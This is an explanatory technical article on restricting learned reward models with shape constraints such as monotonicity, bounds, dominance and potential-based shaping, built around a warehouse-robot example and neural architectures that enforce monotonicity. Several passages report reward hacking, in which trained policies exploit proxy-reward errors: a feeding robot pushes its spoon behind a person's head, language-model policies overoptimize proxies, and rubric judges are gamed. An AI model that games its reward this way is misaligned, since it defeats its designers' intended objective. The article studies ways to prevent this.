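# Shape constraints on learned reward models: ruling out outcomes known to be bad

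## Why would anyone restrict what a reward model can learn?

A reward model is a function, learned from human feedback, that gives an outcome or a response a numerical score. Engineers use it to train a policy (the rule an agent uses to choose actions, or a language model uses to choose responses) on tasks where nobody can write a satisfactory formula for success. A shape constraint limits how the score can change with the inputs across a whole region, not only at the data points. For example, it might require that the score never rise as damage increases. Designers impose these constraints because a reward model also scores outcomes that no person has judged, and some of those scores are badly wrong in ways the designers could have foreseen.

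Learned reward models grew out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Traditionally, a designer wrote the reward by hand. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the alternative to two groups who independently proposed in 2011 that an agent's objective could come from qualitative judgements, such as which of two behaviours is better. Much of the later work first learns a reward model from the judgements, then trains a policy on the model's scores. According to the survey, separating these steps lets engineers use ordinary supervised learning methods for the first, test the reward model by itself, and train the agent on episodes that nobody has labelled. However, training on unlabelled episodes also creates problems.

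### Fitting a reward to comparisons

For language models, the usual recipe begins with a starting policy that produces two responses to the same prompt. An annotator picks the better one. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the standard assumption that links these choices to a score, the Bradley–Terry model. Under it, the probability of preferring one item to another is the logistic function of their difference in reward:

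P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%. To fit the model, engineers adjust its parameters to minimise the average, over all recorded comparisons, of

−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

The loss is large when the model scores the loser above the winner, and it shrinks towards zero as the winner's lead grows.

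Policy training comes next. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the responses with above-average scores more probable. No annotator takes part in the basic version of this stage. Training uses the learned score as a proxy reward in place of the intended reward, which is the score the designers would give if they could judge every outcome correctly.

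The loss depends only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the fit. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that when episodes vary in length, two rewards that differ by a constant at each step can give identical preference probabilities but have different optimal policies. For example, an agent that earns an extra point at every step has a reason to prolong the episode.

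### A warehouse robot

An invented example shows a more damaging gap. Designers score a warehouse robot's shift on two features (measured properties that the reward model takes as input): parcels delivered, d, and items broken, b. Annotators compare recorded shifts in which the robot delivered up to ten parcels and broke between zero and three items. The fitted reward is

r = d − 4b + 0.6b².

This function gives sensible rewards on the recorded shifts. With deliveries fixed, breakage contributes 0, −3.4, −5.6 and −6.6 as b goes from zero to three. Each further broken item lowers the reward by less than the one before, which may well reflect how people judge a shift that has already gone badly. But a parabola that flattens out must then turn back up, and this one does so at b ≈ 3.3, just past the edge of the data. The fourth broken item adds 0.2 to the reward, and at b = 8 breakage contributes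 +6.4, more than breaking nothing would. A robot that delivers four parcels and breaks eight items therefore scores 10.4, while one that delivers ten parcels and breaks nothing scores 10.

A second function could equal r for up to three broken items and stay flat at d − 6.6 from there on. It assigns the same probability as r to every comparison in the data set, so the Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both, and adding more comparisons of shifts with three or fewer breakages would not change that. Yet at b = 8 the functions differ by 13 points. Which one is learned depends on the learning method's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to settle on some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Here that bias came from the choice of a quadratic formula, which nobody made with eight broken items in mind.

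The designers know that more breakage never raises the reward, so r(d, b + 1) ≤ r(d, b) for every d and b. This is a monotonicity constraint, which requires that the reward never rises (or, for a desirable feature, never falls) when one feature increases and the others stay fixed. The parabola violates it as early as the fourth broken item, while the function with the flat tail satisfies it. The designers can state this constraint without data from a shift with eight breakages. Other kinds of knowledge, about ranges, signs or slopes, require other constraints.

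### Why training finds the error

The learned reward is the intended reward plus an error. The training loss keeps this error small near the data, but nothing does so elsewhere. Optimisation pushes the policy towards large positive errors as well as high intended reward, so it makes visits far from the data more likely. A single region with wrongly high scores is enough to mislead the policy if the policy can reach it. Negative errors do less harm, since they only steer the policy away from something good.

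Whether the policy reaches the high reward for heavy breakage depends on where its search starts and how large its steps are. If a warehouse robot starts with no breakages and its policy changes in small steps, its reward would fall at first as breakages increase, and it might never get past the dip. An early policy that breaks five items a shift is already past the dip, so every small step towards more breakage raises its reward.

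In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced failures of this type in three simulated robot tasks. They programmed a true reward, used it to label 52,326 comparisons, fitted a reward model to the labels and trained a policy on the learned reward. As a control, they trained a second policy on the true reward. Each pair of numbers below gives the result for the first policy, then the control.

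| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Learned reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target with an arm | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

The learned reward scored the worse policy higher in all three tasks. Poor policy training therefore cannot explain the result, since training did raise the learned reward. High accuracy on unseen comparisons did not reveal the problem because those comparisons came from the same distribution as the training data.

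The feeding task closely resembles the warehouse example. In nearly all the recorded runs, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth shrinks as the distance does. The reward model learned to reward a decrease in the signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, and the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head and even behind it. A rule that the reward never rises with the distance between spoon and mouth would have prevented this error. It would not have prevented the error in the reaching task, where the arm folded up and spun because the model rewarded a joint's velocity.

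The best-known measurements for language models come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement and called its output the gold score. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model, trained smaller proxy reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on those labels, and optimised GPT-3-era policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed D(α − β log D), where D is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold scores.

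Under the simple noise assumptions that Gao and colleagues analysed, random noise in the proxy could not by itself explain the fall, because the gold score would keep rising, though more slowly than the proxy score. They attributed the fall mainly to policies producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding extra length well past the point where it helps. The gold score was also a model's output, so the experiment could not measure any gap between what annotators choose and what they want.

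Engineers can collect fresh comparisons from the current policy and refit the reward model, which takes time and money. They can also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point. This keeps the policy closer to the data but, as Ackermann and colleagues note, also limits how much it can learn. Some recent projects have dropped the penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. A shape constraint changes the reward model instead. It needs no new labels and applies far from the data, but the designers must know something true about that region, because a mistaken rule would apply there too.

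### Three meanings of "impossible"

Discussions of what a reward model ought to exclude can run together several things that people call impossible.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a transition from one state to another impossible if the environment gives it zero probability under the chosen action. They prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even unlimited comparisons of possible stretches of behaviour, with choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, place no constraint on the reward for impossible transitions. This is harmless while the environment stays the same, because the agent never collects that reward. It can cause harm when a robot moves from a simulator to a real building, where transitions that the simulator excluded may happen. Skalse and colleagues show that when rewards depend on the resulting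 state, a reward function can fit the training environment perfectly and still take any expected value wherever the new environment behaves differently.

Some scores are wrong for any outcome. Suppose each delivered parcel is worth one point, nothing else earns credit, and no shift allows more than ten deliveries. Then no shift should score above 10, so the fitted formula must be wrong when it gives 16.4 to a shift with ten deliveries and eight breakages. An upper bound of 10 on the reward would rule out that score. It would still allow the 9.4 that the formula gives to three deliveries with eight breakages, which is higher than the score for nine deliveries with no breakages.

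A shift with eight broken items belongs to neither group, because the robot can break that many and a score of 9.4 is an ordinary number. The designers know that such a shift should never receive a high reward, which makes it a ruled-out outcome. Unlimited comparisons would settle its score, unlike the scores of the transitions that Skalse and colleagues call impossible, but someone would first have to let the robot break things to record an answer everyone already knew. Shape constraints on reward models are mainly useful for outcomes like this one.

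### Learned rewards in 2026

Language-model developers rely on learned scores less than they did in 2022. They generally use a program to set the reward when it can check the answer, as with a sum or a suite of software tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, advises making tasks checkable wherever possible. A program returns the same score every time and needs very little computation, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes rule-based rewards as computationally light, interpretable and less susceptible to reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward while leaving the intended reward unchanged or lowering it. According to the guide, programs mostly cannot check open-ended helpfulness, and developers still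 use learned rewards for it.

Reward models take different forms at different developers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped conventional reward models that output a single number. For tasks that are hard to check, the language model being trained also acts as the judge and scores responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference. The judge learns from preference pairs through a loss much like the Bradley–Terry loss used in older reward models. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, learned outcome reward models and language-model judges. It explains that rules are precise but cover only what a deterministic check can express, outcome reward models give steady signals but are easier to exploit, and judges are harder to exploit but vary more from one evaluation to the next. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*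 (2026), the reward combines a judge's rubric score and a rule-based check, weighted nine to one, and the check is there to guard against reward hacking.

A language-model judge that replaces a reward model is still a proxy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case in which judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. A stronger checker did not eliminate this disagreement. Ackermann and colleagues class reward models, rule-based rewards and language-model judges as proxy rewards because each approximates a score that nobody can compute directly.

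The case for constraining a learned reward is therefore narrower in language models than it was a few years ago, but it remains. Constraints are also harder to write for text. A designer can write a rule about b in the warehouse model because b is one of its inputs. A reward model for text takes in words, so someone must first decide which measured property of a response the rule should use.

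## What prior knowledge can be written as a shape constraint?

Once designers have chosen the features of an outcome, they can write what they know about its reward as inequalities. Let r(x) be the reward, where x lists the features and xᵢ is one of them. A shape constraint requires an inequality to hold at every x in some region, whether or not the data contain outcomes there. *Multidimensional Shape Constraints* (Gupta, Louidor and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with conditions on averages over a sample. A condition such as "shifts with breakages score lower on average" can hold across the recorded warehouse shifts even if the fitted formula gives 16.4 to a shift with ten deliveries and eight breakages. It can also stop holding once training changes which shifts the robot produces.

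### Conditions on a single feature

Monotonicity is the most popular shape constraint in machine learning. For a harmful feature and a smooth reward it requires

∂r/∂xᵢ ≤ 0 for every x,

and for a beneficial feature the inequality points the other way. For a count such as broken items, a difference replaces the derivative: r(d, b + 1) ≤ r(d, b). Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, even express ethical principles in this form. The inequality is weak, so the reward may stay flat. The function with the flat tail, which scores every shift with three or more breakages at d − 6.6, satisfies it although the ninth breakage costs nothing. Designers who want every breakage to cost at least one point have to require more, namely r(d, b + 1) ≤ r(d, b) − 1.

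A sign restriction can apply to an output, a weight or a slope. Designers might build the reward from several terms and require the collision term to be zero or negative everywhere, so that it can never increase the reward. In a linear reward, r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, each weight is also the slope for its feature, so a non-positive weight on b gives monotonicity. In a nonlinear model, the weight and the slope can have different signs. The warehouse formula has a weight of −4 on b, but its slope is −4 + 1.2b, which turns positive just past three broken items.

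An upper bound on a region takes the form r(x) ≤ M for every x in a set B. The set might contain all shifts with five or more broken items, or all responses that include a stranger's home address. The bound does not constrain how outcomes within B rank against each other.

Invariance to a feature xᵢ means that the reward has zero slope in it, ∂r/∂xᵢ = 0. Response length is the usual example, since designers often want a reward model to ignore it. They could delete length if it were a separate input, but a model that takes in the words of a response can recover the length from them. The designers must therefore compare responses that differ in length but match in everything else that matters, and decide what that includes. For example, a longer answer often contains more facts, and perhaps it should score higher for those.

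A Lipschitz constraint limits how much the reward may change per unit of distance between two inputs:

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y).

A limit on how fast the reward can change could express the knowledge that moving a feeding robot's spoon by a millimetre never changes the reward much. Such a limit excludes narrow spikes but is much less useful far from the data, as the warehouse example shows. The first broken item lowers the reward by 3.4 points, so any limit that fits the recorded shifts must allow a change of at least 3.4 points per item. Breakage contributes −6.6 at three items, so a function within that limit can climb to −6.6 + 5 × 3.4 = +10.4 at eight, which is higher than the parabola's mistaken value of +6.4.

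A shape constraint must also specify the region where it holds. *Shape-Constrained Regression using Sum of Squares Polynomials* (Curmei and Hall, 2020) limits derivatives only over a box, meaning a range for each feature. If the box ends at b = 5, the reward for eight breakages is unrestricted.

### Curves and peaks

Designers sometimes know how a slope should change as well as its sign. Gupta, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization*, say that a function has diminishing returns in an input if it is increasing and concave, or decreasing and convex. In their example, a renter strongly prefers 60 square metres to 50 but cares less about the step from 90 to 100. For a smooth reward and a beneficial feature, the two conditions are

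∂r/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 and ∂²r/∂xᵢ² ≤ 0.

A reward for the number of worked examples in an explanation might have this shape, because the second example helps more than the ninth.

Both conditions are necessary. The warehouse parabola is decreasing and convex on the recorded shifts. Beyond them it stays convex but starts to rise, so a convexity constraint alone would not rule it out. A decreasing, concave reward could never rise, since each breakage would lower the reward by at least as much as the previous one, but it would contradict the judgements in the data.

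With several features, designers must also decide whether returns diminish for each feature separately or along every line through the feature space. Gupta, Bahri and colleagues illustrate the difference with a party whose success equals (guests × bottles of wine)^0.8. Adding only guests or only wine brings diminishing returns, but doubling both multiplies success by 2^1.6, or about three, so returns accelerate when the two grow together. Requiring diminishing returns along every line, known as joint concavity, would rule out this function. The researchers found it easier to judge when the constraint on each feature separately was warranted.

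Their look-up-table models guarantee the shape only within a specified range for each input. Outside that range, the model clips the input to the nearest limit, which makes the function flat there. Clipping b at three would turn the warehouse parabola into the function with the flat tail.

For other features, both too little and too much are bad. A robot that grips a parcel too weakly drops it, and one that grips too hard crushes it. Unimodality describes a reward with a single peak. Zhao, Louidor and colleagues (2022), in *Global Optimization Networks*, define it through a maximiser x*: the function never increases along any ray that starts there. In symbols, for every direction v,

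r(x* + εv) ≤ r(x* + δv) whenever ε ≥ δ ≥ 0.

Gupta, Louidor and colleagues defined unimodality in 2020 using a minimiser, so the definition needs a maximiser instead when applied to a reward. Every concave function with a maximum is unimodal, but a unimodal function can also have long flat tails, which suit outcomes that are all about equally bad. The models of Zhao and colleagues can learn where the peak lies, so designers only need to know that there is one.

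### Conditions on several features

Some knowledge concerns how features compare or interact. Suppose a reward model scores answers on accuracy a and politeness p, each from 0 to 10. Designers who think accuracy matters more can impose what Gupta and colleagues call monotonic dominance:

∂r/∂a ≥ ∂r/∂p ≥ 0 for every x.

One more point of accuracy then always adds at least as much to the reward as one more point of politeness. What this means depends on the units. If designers rescaled politeness to run from 0 to 100, each of its points would add a tenth as much to the reward, and the same inequality would be much weaker. The scaled version therefore includes a rate C: ∂r/∂a ≥ C × ∂r/∂p. Setting C = 10 would restore the original requirement. Range dominance is looser, requiring only that moving accuracy from its worst to its best value changes the reward at least as much as moving politeness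 across its range, whatever the other features are. An extra point of politeness could still outweigh an extra point of accuracy at some points within those ranges.

Two features are complements if each makes the other more valuable. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, in *Shape Constraints for Set Functions*, introduced two versions for cases where one feature measures something and the other shows how far to trust the measurement. Take a reward that depends on an answer's average user rating a and the number of raters n. The Edgeworth constraint requires

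∂²r/∂a∂n ≥ 0,

so a higher rating adds more when more people have rated the answer. The trapezoid constraint requires the reward to rise with a, and also requires extra raters to lower the reward (or leave it unchanged) at the lowest rating and to raise it (or leave it unchanged) at the highest.

The difference between the Edgeworth and trapezoid constraints matters for bad outcomes. The function r = n(1 + a) satisfies the Edgeworth constraint because its mixed derivative is 1. But if ratings start at zero, an answer with the lowest possible rating gains a point under it for each additional person who dislikes the answer. The trapezoid constraint excludes this function.

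Gupta and colleagues add a third version, joint monotonicity, which requires ∂r/∂a + ∂r/∂b ≥ 0. It suits features that are good only together. Adding an unsupported factual claim to an answer may lower the reward, but adding a claim with a source for it should not. This condition also depends on units, because it assumes one source is enough for one claim.

Diminishers reverse the Edgeworth inequality, so ∂²r/∂a∂b ≤ 0 and each feature matters less when the other is large. In the researchers' example, people care less about a coffee shop's star rating the farther away it is. A reward for medical answers might apply this constraint to a warning at the start and the same warning at the end, because the second adds little once the first is there.

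Evidence on whether these constraints improve a fitted model comes from ordinary prediction tasks, where the effects are modest. Gupta and colleagues trained models to predict how often people install an app, using only apps in the "Family" category, and tested them on the other categories. The mean squared error was 1.279 without constraints, 1.276 with three monotonicity constraints and 1.250 after they added dominance. They tried several dominance constraints and reported the best result, so the last figure probably overstates the benefit. When they split the apps at random, so that training and test data were alike, the constraints made no statistically significant difference.

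In one experiment from the 2018 work on diminishing returns, an unconstrained neural network predicted jigsaw puzzle sales better than the best constrained model. The network's error was 5,652 and the constrained model's was 6,927, on a set of 156 puzzles with test puzzles from a different distribution. But average error is an incomplete test of a reward model. Training pushes a policy toward the reward model's worst errors, and a constraint might remove one of those without changing the average much.

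### Ways to encode "never good"

Suppose the warehouse designers want to express that a shift with eight broken items is never good. Several of the conditions above would partly express this, each under different assumptions about the features.

Monotonicity in b makes the weakest assumption. The designers need a reliable count of breakages and must know whether more breakages make a shift better or worse. But the constraint only compares shifts with the same number of deliveries. The function with the flat tail satisfies it and still gives a higher reward to a shift with ten deliveries and eight breakages (3.4) than to one with three deliveries and no breakages (3).

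An upper bound caps the reward for bad shifts at the reward for a reference outcome. The designers could require r(d, b) ≤ r(0, 0) whenever b ≥ 5, so that no shift with five or more breakages scores higher than one in which the robot stays in its dock. They would then have to justify the threshold. A shift with ten deliveries and four breakages can keep its score of 3.4, which creates an incentive to stop at four breakages.

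Scaled dominance removes the threshold and puts an exchange rate in its place. If each broken item must cost at least as much as C deliveries earn, then

−∂r/∂b ≥ C × ∂r/∂d ≥ 0.

The fitted formula values the first three breakages at 3.4, 2.2 and 1.0 deliveries, so C = 1 is the highest rate consistent with it. If a delivery is still worth one point, even this low rate means that eight breakages contribute at most −6.6 − 5 = −11.6, and a shift with ten deliveries scores no more than −1.6. With seven or more breakages, no permitted number of deliveries can raise the score to the idle robot's. The designers must believe that the rate holds for the eighth breakage as well as the third, and they have no judgements about that many breakages to check it against.

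Designers may decide that no benefit can make up for an injury to a person. They can add a flag h that equals 1 if someone was hurt and 0 otherwise, and require r(x, h = 1) ≤ r(y, h = 0) for all x and y. Every shift with an injury then scores no higher than any shift without one. This requires a very accurate detector, because a false alarm forces an excellent shift to score no higher than a day of doing nothing, and the constraint does not penalize an injury that the detector misses. The flag also treats a bruise and a broken leg alike unless the designers add a measure of severity.

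The correct type of constraint can also depend on the choice of feature. For the feeding robot that Tien and colleagues trained, the reward should fall as the distance between spoon and mouth grows, which is a monotonicity constraint. If the feature is instead the signed difference in position, the reward should peak at zero and fall on both sides, which is unimodality with a known maximiser. A monotonicity constraint on the signed difference, in the direction that the recorded runs suggested, would have made the error permanent.

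### What a number means in a reward

Many of these inequalities originated in models that predict prices or sales, where zero has an obvious meaning. A reward model fitted to comparisons has no natural zero, because only the differences between its scores affect the fit. A bound such as "r ≤ 0 for shifts with five to eight broken items" can therefore be met by lowering every score equally. In the warehouse formula, subtracting 20 is enough. Ten deliveries with eight breakages then score −3.6, and ten deliveries with no breakages score −10. The ranking is as wrong as before, and a policy update that favours above-average scores would not change.

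The bound becomes meaningful when the designers choose a zero point, for example by setting the score of the idle robot to 0. Then "r ≤ 0" is equivalent to r(d, b) ≤ r(0, 0), and subtracting a constant from every score no longer helps satisfy it. Sign restrictions on outputs need such a zero point, but restrictions on slopes don't, because adding a constant leaves slopes unchanged.

Multiplying all scores by a positive number changes the preference probabilities in the Bradley–Terry model as written earlier, so the data determine the scale. But engineers may rescale rewards after fitting them. Doubling every score doubles the steepest slope, so a Lipschitz limit of 5 has to become 10, while a monotonicity constraint still holds unchanged.

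If annotators always chose the better outcome without error, comparisons of finished outcomes would show only their order, and any increasing transformation of the reward, even a nonlinear one, would fit equally well. Whether the reward was concave would then depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Skalse and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry noise supplies the missing information, because the frequency of each choice indicates how far apart two rewards are, and that many other kinds of noise would not. Choices between gambles would also supply it, since they prove that preferences over lotteries of whole episodes determine the total reward up to a positive rescaling and a shift.

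The table sets out which constraints survive each operation.

| Constraint | Adding a constant | Multiplying by c > 0 | Any increasing transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity, invariance, unimodality | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Monotonic dominance, trapezoid, joint monotonicity | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Bound relative to a reference outcome | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Range dominance, diminishing returns, Edgeworth, diminishers | Holds | Holds | Can fail |
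| Lipschitz limit L | Holds | Limit becomes cL | Can fail |
| Bound at a fixed number M | Bound shifts | Bound becomes cM | Can fail |

Taking a square root can break the Edgeworth constraint. The function a + b satisfies the constraint with equality, since raising a from 0 to 1 adds 1 whatever b is. For √(a + b), the same step adds 1 when b = 0 but only 0.41 when b = 1, so the features have become diminishers, meaning that raising one reduces the gain from raising the other.

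### Steps, totals and final outcomes

The warehouse formula scores a complete shift. Many agents instead receive a reward at every step and learn to maximise the return, which is the sum of these rewards over an episode. The sum often includes a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A constraint on the reward for a single step can mean something quite different from the same constraint on the return.

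Let each broken item cost one point at the moment it breaks. Now define a potential Φ, a number attached to each state, equal to twice the number of items broken so far, and reset it to zero when the shift ends. At every step, add the change in potential to the reward. With no discounting, a shift with three breakages looks like this:

| | First break | Second break | Third break | Shift ends | Return |
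|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| Change in potential | +2 | +2 | +2 | −6 | 0 |
| New reward | +1 | +1 | +1 | −6 | −3 |

Each breakage now earns a point when it happens, which violates the rule that breaking things never earns a reward. Yet the return for every shift is the same as before, because the final step subtracts everything the potential added.

This is an instance of potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that such additions never change which policies are optimal. They also proved that any other addition may change them, unless we know more about the environment.

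Comparisons of whole shifts cannot distinguish between the two rewards in the table. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited Bradley–Terry comparisons of complete episodes leave this kind of shaping undetermined, provided that the potential is the same in every starting state. Comparisons of fragments determine it for every transition that can occur, if they include comparisons of a single step with an empty fragment. The empty fragment has a return of zero, so it also supplies the zero point that comparisons of finished outcomes lack. A constraint on one-step rewards therefore adds information that whole-episode comparisons cannot provide, though some of it may not affect the best policy.

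Resetting the potential to zero at the end of an episode is essential. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that for an episode of N steps, the shaped return equals the original return plus γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_N the last. Of the two added terms, the agent can affect only the one for the final state. Without the reset, three breakages would end with a return of −3 + 6 = +3, and the robot would do best by breaking as much as it could. In Grześ's counterexample, an agent chooses between a final state worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and another worth 100 with a potential of 10. If the potentials stay in place, the agent prefers the state worth 0 for any discount factor above 10/99. The same can happen when engineers cut training episodes off after a fixed number of steps, so Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever an episode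 stops.

A reward can obey the one-step rule and still encourage damage. Suppose a robot loses one point for knocking over a stack of boxes and gains three for rebuilding it. Knocking over the stack never earns a positive reward at the step where it happens, but each round of knocking down and rebuilding returns the robot to its starting state with two extra points. Without discounting, no potential can produce this gain, because changes in potential sum to zero when the robot returns to the same state. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to added rewards that lack this potential-based form.

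Designers therefore have to specify whether an inequality applies to the one-step reward, the return or the score of a final outcome. For the robot with the boxes, a useful rule would constrain the return, so that an episode with more collapses and otherwise the same result never has a higher total. The choice is simpler when a reward model gives one score to a finished response or shift, because that score is already the total and r(d, b + 1) ≤ r(d, b) constrains it directly.

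## How can a network be built so that it cannot break the constraint?

The warehouse robot's reward model needs to satisfy r(d, b + 1) ≤ r(d, b) even on shifts nobody has recorded. A hard constraint holds for every input, either because the model's structure guarantees it or because someone has proved it after training. Training encourages a soft constraint but does not guarantee it.

Training a network on sensible data does not by itself make it monotonic. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues trained networks on four standard data sets and then searched for violations in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020). Fuel economy ought to fall as a car's weight, engine displacement or horsepower rises, yet they found violations for as many as half of the cars. The highest figure across the data sets was 98%. Plots of the fitted function can fail to reveal these violations.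 *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that predicts whether people arrested in Florida will reoffend. Around one person's record, the predicted risk rises with each of four criminal-history features when the others stay fixed, but the paper also shows a record with less criminal history than another and a higher predicted risk.

### Non-negative weights

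A neural network passes its inputs through layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum and applies a fixed function called the activation. The oldest way to make the whole network increasing is to make every layer increasing.

If two inputs satisfy x₁ ≤ x₂, non-negative weights keep their weighted sums in the same order. Adding the same constant to both sums preserves that order, and so does applying an increasing activation. The first layer's outputs are therefore in order, and the same argument applies to each later layer. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this argument as a proof by induction. It also describes a common way to keep the weights non-negative, which is to train unrestricted parameters and use their squares as the weights.

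For a harmful feature such as the number of broken items, b, engineers feed in −b. A feature with no constraint can have first-layer weights of either sign, since only the later layers have to preserve order.

The choice of activation matters more than this proof suggests. Most modern networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), or a similar function. ReLU is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, and so is ReLU applied to a convex function, because ReLU never decreases. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can therefore fit only convex functions, however large it is. *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Runje and Shankaranarayana, 2023) illustrates this with x³ between −1 and 1, which is concave for negative x. Going from 2 to 32 neurons barely improved the fit.

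Convexity imposes a second constraint on the reward, which the designers did not ask for. Each parcel must add at least as much as the one before, which rules out diminishing returns, and each broken item can subtract no more than the one before. In the warehouse data, the third breakage lowers the reward by 1.0 point, so a network that fits the recorded shifts exactly can subtract at most 1.0 for each further breakage. Its contribution from eight breakages must therefore lie between −11.6 and −6.6. If the designers believe that breaking eight items is far worse than that, this network cannot represent their view.

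Bounded activations avoid the problem. The sigmoid, for example, is an S-shaped curve, convex on one side and concave on the other. Networks that use it with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded region as closely as desired. But they are hard to train, because the slope of a sigmoid is almost zero at both ends. The network's output is also bounded, so the reward must level off somewhere, and past that point another broken item barely lowers the reward.

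Runje and Shankaranarayana instead split each layer's neurons among three activations: the original σ(z), its point reflection −σ(−z), and a bounded one built from the two. They proved that the resulting network is a universal approximator. According to *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025), this construction adds no trainable parameters and leaves the optimisation problem unchanged.

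The activation does not have to be bounded. In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) proved that four layers with non-negative weights are enough if the activations alternate between levelling off on the left and on the right. ReLU is flat on the left, and its point reflection, min(0, z), is flat on the right. Applying one after the other gives a ramp that is flat on both sides, and larger weights bring the ramp closer to a step.

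The proof builds a network that passes through any n data points consistent with monotonicity. It first sorts the points by target value. Neurons in the first hidden layer separate pairs of points with straight boundaries, and neurons in the second combine these boundaries into regions. Each neuron in the third hidden layer corresponds to one data point and is active for exactly the data points whose targets are at least as high. For each active neuron, the output layer adds the step from the previous target to that neuron's target. These steps are non-negative, and they sum to the correct value at every data point.

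A ReLU network with an even number of layers and only non-positive weights is also increasing, because each layer reverses the direction of change and the reversals cancel in pairs. A ReLU between two such layers acts like a reflected ReLU between two layers with non-negative weights, so the network effectively alternates between ReLU and reflected ReLU. With four layers, it is therefore a universal approximator of increasing functions, whereas a ReLU network with only non-negative weights can represent only convex functions.

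Such networks can still be hard to train. If every bias starts at zero and the inputs are positive, each ReLU in the first layer outputs zero and passes no learning signal back. Sartor and colleagues therefore let the weights take either sign and choose the activation to match:

output = W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + bias,

where W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The first term rises with x. In the second, σ(−x) falls as x rises, and the negative weight turns the fall into a rise. No setting of the weights can break monotonicity.

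### Minimums and maximums

Min-max networks, which Joseph Sill introduced in the 1990s, compute groups of linear functions with non-negative weights, take the largest value in each group, and then take the smallest of those values. The maximum or minimum of increasing functions is also increasing. The network's curvature comes from the maximums, which produce convex bends, and the minimums, which produce concave ones.

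A single minimum can express a warehouse reward that a ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot:

r = min(d − b, d + 6 − 3b).

Each of the first three broken items deducts one point, and each later one deducts three. Min-max networks are universal approximators too, but Liu and colleagues say they do not work well in practice. This is partly because only one of the linear functions determines the output for any given input, so training on that input adjusts only that function. Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, credits a smooth version published in 2024 with making these networks trainable.

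### Lattices

A lattice stores the reward at the points of a grid and interpolates between them. Let d and b now run from 0 to 1, where d = 1 stands for ten parcels and b = 1 for eight broken items. The smallest possible grid has four corners, with these values:

| | No breakage (b = 0) | Heavy breakage (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No parcels (d = 0) | 0 | −7 |
| Ten parcels (d = 1) | 10 | 2 |

Inside the square, each corner counts for more the closer the outcome is to it:

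r(d, b) = 0·(1 − d)(1 − b) + 10·d(1 − b) − 7·(1 − d)b + 2·db = 10d − 7b − db.

The slope in breakage is −7 − d. It runs from −7 for an idle robot to −8 for a busy one, so it is negative everywhere. Two inequalities between corners are enough to guarantee a negative slope. With no parcels, heavy breakage must score below no breakage (−7 < 0), and with ten parcels it must do so again (2 < 10). The slope at any d is a weighted average of the differences along these two edges:

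∂r/∂b = (1 − d)(−7 − 0) + d(2 − 10) = −7 − d.

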